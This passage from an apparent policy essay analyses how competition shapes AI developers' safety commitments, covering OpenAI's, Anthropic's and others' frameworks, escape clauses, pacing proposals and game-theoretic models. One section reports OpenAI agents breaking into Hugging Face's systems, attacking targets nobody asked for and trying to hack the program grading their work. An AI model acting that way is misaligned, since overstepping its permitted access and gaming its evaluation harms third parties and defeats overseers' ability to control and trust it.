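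If the two sets of safeguards fail independently, the criminal succeeds 68% of the time before OpenAI relaxes its safeguards and 80% afterwards. So whether a careless rival makes other developers' care pointless depends on whether their safeguards miss the same requests. The argument that it does is weaker still for models that might do harm on their own, because every poorly controlled model adds another chance of an accident.

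In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update its Preparedness Framework before any model reached Critical, the framework's highest danger level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique posted online, noted that the company had not yet specified how it would respond to that level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out such capabilities in a coming model, Astra. Eleven days later it was still rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI classed Astra as Critical on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*. Near the end of that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* showed that the company was still working on a framework for the safety evidence it wanted before each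 major training run.

OpenAI's conduct was better than its written commitments. It published the August finding within a day, slowed some of its training and required its strictest security for work on Astra. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that monitoring alone uses roughly 20% as much computing as the work being monitored. A purely commercial company might have kept quiet and spent less. But OpenAI acted just after its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, when silence would also have been risky.

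### Anthropic and the promise to pause alone

Anthropic published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It made if-then commitments: if a model reached a certain capability, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place or delay the model until it did. For example, a model that could help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon would need filters against such requests and better protection against theft.

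Anthropic kept this promise when it came due, turning on the stricter safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic (2026) reports that its staff built more accurate filters because they had to comply, and that the cost to the company was reasonable.

Anthropic also amended the policy. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, because the shorter interval had left teams too little time for thorough testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May 2025, eight days before it announced the stricter safeguards, it removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves those safeguards had to stop. Anthropic argued that the main danger at that level came from many users getting round the filters, and that few employees could steal a model. The argument is reasonable,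 but a company is a poor judge of whether rules are too strict when they are about to bind it. Other amendments added duties, including a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

In its rewrite of 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed the central promise of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company now separates the measures it plans to take whatever its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". If one developer paused while others carried on, it argues, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

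Anthropic gave other reasons too. Tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which weakened the case for asking other companies and governments to act. Federal policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth. The strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to build alone, since RAND had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". But if no company can protect a model from theft by a hostile state, that could justify a rule against building the model yet as much as it justifies a weaker rule.

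The rewritten policy contains these commitments about competitors, most of which apply once Anthropic has a "highly capable" model:

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay until there is a strong argument that the model is safe, or until the lead is gone |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures | Delay until its own measures are at least as good |
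| A competitor uses a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |
| A close competitor has weak safety measures | No commitment to delay |

The last row is an inference from what the policy leaves out, and Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the commitments don't cover. But that row describes the situation in which a race is most dangerous. That situation also resembles the present, with several developers close together and no agreed safety standard.

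The trigger depends heavily on Anthropic's own judgment. A model is "highly capable" if it could replace all of the company's researchers and research engineers at up to five times their cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the rate of progress. If capability would normally grow ninefold in a year by the policy's measure, doubling the rate means 81-fold growth. In July, Anthropic specified that it would not count cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors keep the overall rate of progress flat. This version of the threshold may soon matter, because Anthropic has warned investors that it could "imminently" meet its definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

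Outside checks have become stronger in some ways. Anthropic publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. If the company justifies going ahead largely on the grounds that rivals pose similar risks, its board and its trust must both approve the report. But outside review is compulsory only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the trust asks for it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, so their criticism could arrive after the company has made its decision.

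### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 contains a competitor clause with fewer conditions than OpenAI's. Google describes some of its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warns that whether it adopts them may depend on whether other organisations do. It doesn't promise to announce when it relaxes a safeguard, or to stay ahead of the least careful rival.

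Under its framework, also from February 2025, Meta would stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack if it couldn't reduce the danger. On a natural reading, a model doesn't "uniquely enable" an attack if another model already on the market gives criminals the same help, so a rival's release could lift the restriction without any change to Meta's policy.

A safety commitment can be clear and still offer little protection. In August 2025, xAI set the clearest triggers of all. It would release a model only if the model answered fewer than one in twenty requests for dangerous information and was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. A model that was dishonest 49% of the time on MASK would meet the second condition.

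None of these commitments sets a penalty for breaking it, so the table below compares them on the other three tests.

| Commitment | Clear trigger | Outside check | Exit when keeping it is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Partly | None | OpenAI decides which projects qualify |
| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | Partly | Public notice if it uses the clause | A rival releases a dangerous model without similar safeguards |
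| Anthropic's policy, 2023 | Clear for near-term models only | Limited | Anthropic can amend the policy |
| Anthropic's policy, July 2026 | Weak | Public reports and some outside review | Anthropic has no significant lead, or a rival is careless |
| Google DeepMind's framework, February 2025 | Partly | Limited | Other developers don't adopt similar safeguards |
| Meta's framework, February 2025 | Weak | Limited | The danger isn't unique to Meta's model |
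| xAI's framework, August 2025 | Clear | One of the tests is public | xAI can change the tests |

### An escape route or an honest statement

Critics see these clauses as ways for companies to get out of their commitments. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes the February rewrite as abandoning many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, blames the companies for the pressure they now cite. "It's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place," Tegmark said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*, arguing that the race might not have escalated if they had pushed to turn their voluntary commitments into law.

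Holden Karnofsky, who led Anthropic's rewrite of the policy, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* by writing that the policy had always warned that the company might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He conceded that people had easily got the impression of a company "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. On the forum LessWrong, commenters on his piece disputed how conditional the promise had been. One pointed to an earlier explanation that promised delay "if needed", and thought it would be odd to read this as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

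In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, an AI governance research centre, sides narrowly with the defenders of the change. It would rather a company be honest about its constraints than make a promise it won't keep, but it worries that rivals will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

A conditional promise can work better than an unconditional one. In the two-company example, suppose A promises to wait whatever B does. B then earns $11.5 billion by releasing on time and $9.5 billion by waiting, so it releases. If A instead promises to wait only if B waits, B earns $9.5 billion by waiting and $9 billion by releasing, so it waits too. This works only if B believes A will keep its promise, even though A could earn $11.5 billion by breaking it, and if each company can check what the other is doing.

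Most of the actual clauses don't work like this. OpenAI's clause describes when the company may lower its safeguards, but includes no offer to raise them if a rival does. Anthropic makes such an offer in the second row of its table, but every competitor with a highly capable model has to meet the condition. A single careless developer, perhaps in another country, would release Anthropic from the commitment even if OpenAI and Google had met the condition.

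The claim that acting alone achieves little is also too strong. In Gan's model, one developer's restraint reduced risk by a quarter as much as a common rule would, but that developer lost nearly all its chance of winning. Such a large loss for a small shared benefit is a good reason for a company not to promise an unlimited pause, but a weak reason not to promise a limited one, such as three months.

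A company that sincerely believes only common rules can work should lobby hard for them. Anthropic's policy requires it to report on its lobbying for such rules whenever it relies on comparisons with rivals. Its public call for binding tests suggests that its belief is sincere, but its private draft of a weaker law fits the critics' view better.

### Twenty per cent of the computing

In July 2023, OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to controlling AI systems much smarter than people. It formed a team called Superalignment to do this. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received the promised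 computing power and that the company had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The promise failed most of the tests, even though it gave a specific figure. OpenAI never published the total that the 20% referred to, so outsiders couldn't check whether it had kept the promise. It also set no yearly minimum, so it could always say that the computing would come later, and it faced no penalty for falling short.

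OpenAI's promise to give 20% of its computing power to safety research was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered only computing power secured by July 2023. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, an amount that starts as 20% of the total falls to 5% after one year and 1.25% after two. OpenAI could have kept its promise and still used only a tiny share of its later computing power for that research.

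Competition is a likely explanation for the shortfall. A computer running safety experiments can't also train the next model or serve paying customers, so each release by a rival makes the promise harder to keep. But the company was also short of computers and full of personal conflict at the time of the dispute, and some of the decisions may have had little to do with rivals.

### The White House and Seoul commitments

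A government that receives a voluntary promise from a company might hold the company to it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether companies kept the eight commitments of July 2023, including companies that joined later. It uses a detailed scoring sheet based on the commitments to score 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed.

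OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was a little over half. The companies scored lowest on protecting their models from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. These scores measure what companies disclose more than what they do. A company might have excellent security and not disclose it, or publish an impressive policy and ignore it. Outsiders can't tell these companies apart, which is a serious weakness in a promise to the public.

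At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the limits they had set. The deadline was the easiest part to check, and it had some effect. Google, Meta and Microsoft published or updated frameworks that February. xAI published a draft in time and promised a final version within three months, but took six months to release it.

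Many companies promise little in their safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would reach only 52%. The criteria may be too demanding for a technology this new, because aviation regulators had decades of accidents to learn from.

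The Seoul promise not to deploy is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's current policy, which allows it to go ahead with a highly capable model whose risks are high if its rivals' models are just as dangerous. Anthropic could argue that each company sets its own limits under the Seoul commitments and may revise them. If so, companies can get out of the strongest promise the industry made in Seoul the same way they can get out of the weaker ones.

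A company can dispute that it broke a commitment even when the facts are public, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. It released an experimental version in March 2025 and published the first safety document some weeks later. That August, sixty British politicians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google said it had tested the model and kept its promises. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing, so neither side could prove its case.

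For the Future of Life Institute's AI safety index of December 2025, eight experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and a survey of the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five, including Meta and xAI, grades in the D range. No company scored above a D for its plans to prevent a loss of control over AI. The institute campaigns for stricter regulation, so its choice of indicators isn't neutral, and Anthropic has since rewritten its safety policy. Still, the three companies closest to the frontier got the best grades, which suggests that competition doesn't always reward the least careful developer.

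### Time for testing

The time a company allows for testing shows competitive pressure more directly than the wording of its policies does. OpenAI spent about six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. The Washington Post reported that OpenAI compressed the safety tests for GPT-4o into one week in May 2024 to meet a launch date. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that some testers had only days to examine OpenAI's latest models. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

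OpenAI disputes the conclusion. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of preparedness, said that automated tests had let the company strike "a good balance", as reported in The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Automation can do in hours what took people weeks. Companies also release models more often now, so each one differs less from a model they have already tested. But automated tests are likely to miss new kinds of danger, because somebody has to think of a danger before writing a test for it.

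These reports come mostly from unnamed insiders and concern one company, so they are weak evidence about the whole industry, but they fit the pattern in the frameworks. OpenAI has specified what it will test but little about how long testing must take, and a company under pressure will cut testing time it hasn't promised.

### The race to the top

Dario Amodei argues that competition can also make developers safer. In what he calls a "race to the top", a company shows that a responsible practice is possible, and market forces then push its rivals to copy it. He explains in his November essay that the term doesn't mean building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI.

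Amodei's main example is recruitment. He asks people who join Anthropic because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". This could be a strong incentive to adopt it, since top AI researchers are scarce and expensive. Leike joined Anthropic after leaving OpenAI, and so did John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had led its alignment work, according to *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly*. However, Amodei's evidence is his own conversations, and he has an interest in the conclusion. Recruitment can also remove the people most likely to argue for caution inside a rival company.

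Customers sometimes reward a public stand. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, its app rose to the top of Apple's download chart within days, Axios reported in March. The refusal also meets the four tests better than any of the frameworks. Anthropic had written the limits into a contract, the customer could see whether the company enforced them, and Anthropic kept to them even though it lost government business. But OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon within hours, so the military still had a supplier.

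The best-supported effect of competition is that developers imitate each other's safety commitments. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic credits these policies with helping to shape the laws in California and New York and the EU's code of practice. More recently, Anthropic committed to embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with lasting, employee-like access inside a developer. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced in November that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would do similar work at OpenAI. The White House Accord had encouraged the practice between the two announcements, so it is hard to tell how much OpenAI was imitating Anthropic and how much it was responding to political pressure.

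Companies can copy each other's escape clauses as well as their safeguards. In a footnote to its October 2024 policy, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent ones. It would then publicly acknowledge the overall risk and press the government to act. Google's clause followed in February 2025 and OpenAI's in April 2025. The three companies may have reached the idea independently, since they face the same rivals. Still, GovAI's worry that others will copy the 2026 rewrite is reasonable, because when a careful company drops a promise, less careful ones can cite its example to justify doing the same.

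Amodei accepts that his strategy has a drawback. It works best for the leading company, but a careful company also speeds up the field by leading. In 2022, Anthropic finished training an early version of Claude and held it back, partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started one anyway when it released ChatGPT that November. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a head start and gave the public at most a few more months before the race began. Anthropic is now one of the companies competing at the front.

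### Company structures meant to resist profit pressure

Some developers have tried to make their promises more credible by changing who controls the company. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and capped shareholders' returns when it created a commercial arm in 2019. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI explained that uncapped returns might give it an incentive to capture value "without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. The nonprofit's board had a duty to the mission and the power to dismiss the chief executive.

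The board used that power in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all the employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and many of them stood to make money from a planned share sale. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors never said they had acted over a safety risk, so this wasn't a clear test of whether the structure could stop a dangerous release. It did show that a board with full legal authority can still lose to staff and investors who can take the company's value elsewhere.

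OpenAI next removed the cap on returns, when it restructured in October 2025 and gave its investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about a quarter of the equity and the right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed to the change on the condition that a safety committee under the nonprofit have the power to halt a release. That power meets the four tests better than the cap did, because public officials can enforce the agreement.

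OpenAI removed its cap on what investors could earn when it needed more of their money. This is much better evidence that it chose profit over safety than the change to its mission statement. An earlier tax filing promised AI that "safely benefits humanity", but the one from late 2025 omits "safely", as Tufts University professor Alnoor Ebrahim points out in The Fletcher School's *Does AI serve society or shareholders*. Fortune (2026) reports that he sees the omission as evidence of the company choosing profit over safety. However, the new wording almost exactly matches the mission in OpenAI's 2018 charter, and that mission never included the word.

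Two other developers either never got or gave up a legal structure that might have helped them resist competitive pressure. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Google had turned down DeepMind's request for a more independent legal structure after years of talks. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024 without announcing it.

Anthropic's structure relies on its founders and on the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which can elect most of the board. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders will largely run the company as long as enough of them stay, and that founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust gained some power in April 2026, when Anthropic let it demand outside reviews of risk reports and approve the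 reviewers.

The Pentagon dispute and the February rewrite tested this arrangement within days of each other. Shareholders could not force Anthropic to give in to the Pentagon. Anthropic also withdrew its promise to pause even if its competitors kept going. Its rules require board approval for such a change, and the board must consult the trust first, although the trust has no veto. The structure protects the founders' judgment from investors, but it gives outsiders very little protection if the founders themselves decide to drop a promise because of competition.

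## Whether competitors can agree to slow down

Founders who control a company can slow it down, but slowing its rivals takes a law or an agreement. Since July 2026, people inside the leading developers have publicly asked for both. They call the idea pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without stopping development.

These calls are a good test of the incentive argument. If the argument is right, a company in a race would support limits that bind everyone, do little on its own, and prefer limits that leave its own position intact.

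### The letter, the incident and the essay

In July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*, which had 1,386 signatures by mid-September. As *Cooperating against Catastrophe* summarises it, they asked Washington to back work between countries on the tools that pacing would require. The request was modest, but many signatories presumably own shares whose value depends on fast growth.

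That summer OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded their work. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

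This was one of two reasons he gave on 12 September for slowing down. The other was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. He thought that calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He proposed three steps:

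1. Every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

As the incentive argument predicts, Anthropic committed on its own to the first step, outside evaluators, but the second step requires its rivals to take part. Evaluators don't slow a company down by themselves, and only the second step limits speed.

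Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, all agreed with Amodei within hours, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). Altman backed independent auditors and shared standards but said that pacing didn't mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). Endorsing a limit doesn't commit a company to anything specific until somebody writes down what the limit is. Musk's company was also behind, so it stood to gain if the leaders slowed down.

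### The dissenters

Trent thinks that the word "frontier" "functions like a moat" and that fear is Anthropic's main marketing tool. Days before the essay appeared, the researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building these systems sincerely believed the systems could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work there, agreed with Coxon and put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10%. Trent sees all of this as part of the sales pitch, though it would be a strange pitch for a company that was about to ask the public to buy its shares.

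Karpf (2026), *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises an objection that is harder to answer. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. Even if Amodei is sincere, Karpf doesn't see why the industry should be allowed to police itself.

David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, challenged the companies to slow down without waiting for the government. They could answer with the two-company example, in which a company that waits three months alone earns $2 billion less than one that releases on time. Whether that excuse is good enough depends on how dangerous racing is, and Fudenberg and Koh's model shows how.

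### When two profit-seeking firms would slow down

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* models two firms that each choose a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger as long as both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once the more capable firm rises above it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm paces when it moves along with the threshold at speed *g*.

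A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own capability rises and shrink at rate β as its rival's capability rises, with α larger than β. Racing instead of pacing increases a firm's speed by 1 − *g*. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). If one firm races while its rival's speed stays the same, the increase is larger, at (1 − *g*)α, because the rival makes no extra progress to offset it.

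In the simplest version the risk above the threshold is constant, and the outcome depends on how it compares with these two numbers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the threshold rises at half of full speed. A year of full-speed progress adds 30% to a firm's profits and takes 20% from its rival's, and investors discount future profits at 15% a year. The two cutoffs are then 5% and 15%. The paper's formulas give these values for each firm, starting level with each other and with the threshold:

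| Yearly risk of disaster when above the threshold | Value if both race, in years of current profit | Value if both pace | What can last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 12.5 | 10 | Racing |
| 10% | 6.7 | 10 | Racing or pacing |
| 20% | 4 | 10 | Pacing |

At a 3% risk of disaster, racing makes both firms richer even after allowing for the disaster, so neither wants an agreement. At 10%, both would be better off pacing, but a firm whose rival is certain to race still does best by racing. The firms can get stuck either both racing or both pacing, much like players in the race experiment's 60% group, who did best by matching each other. At 20%, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does, because the leader sets the level of danger until the rival catches up.

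Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which the risk is in the middle range and one firm has a small lead. If the leader races, it earns 0.345 (in units of its starting profits). If it slows down and its rival also slows down after catching up, the leader earns 0.370 by the paper's formulas. If the rival catches up and keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340. The leader's decision therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after catching up. The threat of a permanent race can give it reason to expect the rival to slow down. Under this threat, each firm goes slowly as long as the other does, and both race forever once either speeds up.

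High risk doesn't always lead firms to slow down. If they are already far above the threshold, the danger continues during a pause, and safety takes so long to catch up that the leader prefers to keep racing. Faster safety research makes pacing more likely in this model because a firm that paces gives up less growth. If the threshold rose at three-quarters of full speed, the cutoffs in the invented example would fall to 2.5% and 7.5%.

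The firms in the model care only about their own profits. Hubinger's estimate of a more than 10% chance of everyone dying within ten years is a little over 1% a year. Most people would consider that a strong reason to slow down, but in the invented example it is well within the range where both firms race. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms count any of the losses to society, so a conscientious founder matters, as would a law that made firms pay for the harm.

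In the model, Sacks's challenge is fair when the risk is very high, because the leader should slow down even if its rivals don't. At moderate risk, a leader that slows down alone gives up its lead for a short period of safety. An executive who thinks the danger is grave but will slow down only if rivals do is acting as though the risk were moderate.

### Models that rivals can't see

The threat to resume racing works only if each firm can tell when the other has cheated. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag between building a model and deploying it. During the lag, the rival can't see the model, and the model creates neither profits nor risk. If pacing means half speed, a firm that secretly races for six months gains a lead of three months of full-speed progress before its rival can react.

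With the same invented figures, pacing can't last at a risk below 5%, even with no lag. At 5.5% it can last only if the lag is six months or less. At 6% the lag can be up to a year, and at 10% nearly six years. Above 15% pacing can last however long the lag is. So hidden progress is most damaging when the danger is only just high enough to make an agreement worthwhile.

Companies can go months without releasing a model they have built. On 4 December, Anthropic published charts that included internal models from August, September and November, none of which it had released, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best public model, so a rival that judged Anthropic by its products would have underestimated it.

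Fudenberg and Koh suggest that embedded evaluators could shorten the lag by reporting progress before release. But in Armstrong and colleagues' model, where firms cannot make an agreement and punish breaches of it, firms that know each other's strength usually take more risks. Publishing capabilities before there is an agreement to enforce could therefore make the race worse.

### What the companies did

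On 18 August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI later said it had also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access.

OpenAI stopped without waiting for its rivals, so a company in a race can evidently pause briefly. But both pauses came after failures in its own systems. A developer that has just lost control of its agents has a selfish reason to stop, because another break-in could bring lawsuits or a government order. The pauses are weaker evidence that OpenAI would slow down to give safety research time when nothing had gone wrong.

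Anthropic's delay looks more like pacing. Amodei disclosed it with his second essay on 30 November, as Lotz reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026). The company postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. It also began waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one. Amodei wrote in the same essay that embedded evaluators had started work.

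If a six-week delay pushed back all of Anthropic's future profits by the same amount, it would cost shareholders about $19 billion, assuming the same 10% return and $1.75 trillion value as before. But the shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh reports, citing Reuters. Investors may have expected the company to make up the time, or liked the prospect of a law that slowed its rivals too. One morning's trading is weak evidence, but it doesn't fit the idea that investors punish every delay.

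Amodei wants the law to require every company to wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's voluntary wait of two weeks is about a fifth as long. Anthropic's three internal models came about six weeks apart. If each model did all the work on its successor, a two-week wait would reduce the pace of new models to three-quarters of what it would be without a wait, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would reduce it to between a third and two-fifths. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models continue the research during the wait.

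In his September essay, Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement must be pursued "very carefully, if at all". The October prospectus is harder to reconcile with that position. On Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Both statements can be true, and a company that believes both has a strong incentive to ask for a common rule but very little to stop alone.

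Meanwhile, Anthropic went from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 by early December, and OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 to GPT-6.2 Astra. These releases don't contradict the calls for pacing, since nobody had promised to stop, but progress was also speeding up. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines figures for 13 OpenAI models. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token of a text it hasn't seen. On a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, the loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by 0.156 a year since February.

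Loss is a logarithm, so these figures mean that the probability a typical model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%. The change came months before the calls for pacing, so it isn't a broken promise, but it shows how much faster the companies were moving when they said they wanted to slow down. There has been no obvious slowdown since. By 机器之心's reading of the chart, the loss of Anthropic's November model dropped sharply.

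### The White House Accord

On 29 September the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. As Gan describes it, each company is to have four layers of protection:

- internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work;
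- an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord has no penalties and no provisions on speed, though according to its text, turning the steps into law may make sense over time. Reuters reported that the White House said on 3 December that the companies would form their internal teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the internal controls are due a month later. Fixed dates for specific steps, such as hiring an auditor, make the promise easier to check than most voluntary commitments.

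Gan finds that the Accord wouldn't slow the race, because each developer would still gain as much as before from getting ahead. Faster racing would also cancel some of the benefit of better safety work. If audits made safety research 25% more productive and developers kept the same pace, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's main case would fall from 75% to 63%. But because racing would be less dangerous, developers would raise the share of computing they use for capability research from 50% to 61%, and the probability would fall only to 66%. Writing the four layers into law would make them binding but wouldn't change the incentive to race.

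A voluntary pledge to limit speed would fail too, according to Gan. At the slow pace that a common rule would set, delaying another month reduces the cumulative hazard by only 0.25%, while a racing developer would need a reduction of 8.25% to be willing to wait. Each developer would therefore start to speed up again.

That conclusion depends on Gan's assumption that research shares are fixed, because developers that can't change speed can't punish a rival that cheats. The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can, and a purely voluntary agreement between them lasts when risk is in the middle range. Their model also includes a use for the Accord's outside auditors that Gan's leaves out, since an auditor could reveal a secret burst of progress. But the Accord doesn't require companies to publish audit results, and an auditor who reports only to the company it inspects doesn't reassure that company's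 rivals.

### Limits on speed and limits on level

In his second essay, Amodei proposed five principles for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. The 60-to-90-day wait is part of the speed limit.

The essay also goes further on liability and state law than a company in a race would be expected to go. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to go further in most areas and that obeying the new law shouldn't protect a company from being sued. Mowshowitz strongly agrees on both points. Amodei's position on state law is a clear departure from the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October. On liability, he wants to keep the existing kind, which requires proof that a company failed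 to take reasonable care, so he is declining protection from lawsuits rather than accepting new liability. OpenAI, however, had backed such protection in Illinois.

Stanton (2026) notes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January, and their leaders want an AI law. A company that expects such a law has a reason to propose its own version early. That could explain the timing of the essay, but it doesn't easily explain why Amodei asked for more than he had in October.

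OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise over time, but developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each one. The two said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

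In the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) describes a limit that rises only on evidence of sufficient safeguards as a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Downes is right if each developer judges its own safeguards, because a company that wanted to move on would find them sufficient. If an independent body judges them, the limit could hold a developer back for a long time.

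The two plans would affect a leader differently:

| | Amodei's speed limit | OpenAI's capability limits |
|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | How soon a new model can work on its successor | How capable a model can be |
| When a developer may go on | After 60 to 90 days | After showing that its safeguards are sufficient |
| Effect on a leader | Keeps its lead if every developer waits equally long | Stops first, while rivals catch up |
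| Form | Federal law | Shared standards between developers |

Anthropic, which Karpf thought was winning in September, wants a delay, while OpenAI, which earns less, wants a ceiling on capability. Amodei wrote that month that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A leading company could keep its advantage during a delay, but not under a ceiling.

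This fits the incentive argument, though perhaps too neatly. The two companies' best public models are tied on Epoch AI's index, so it isn't clear which company a ceiling would stop first. Amodei's fifth principle could also include limits that would make Anthropic lose its lead. The safest conclusion is that who a limit disadvantages depends on its form, so two companies that both sincerely want to slow down may still be unable to agree on how.

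### Disagreement over the measure

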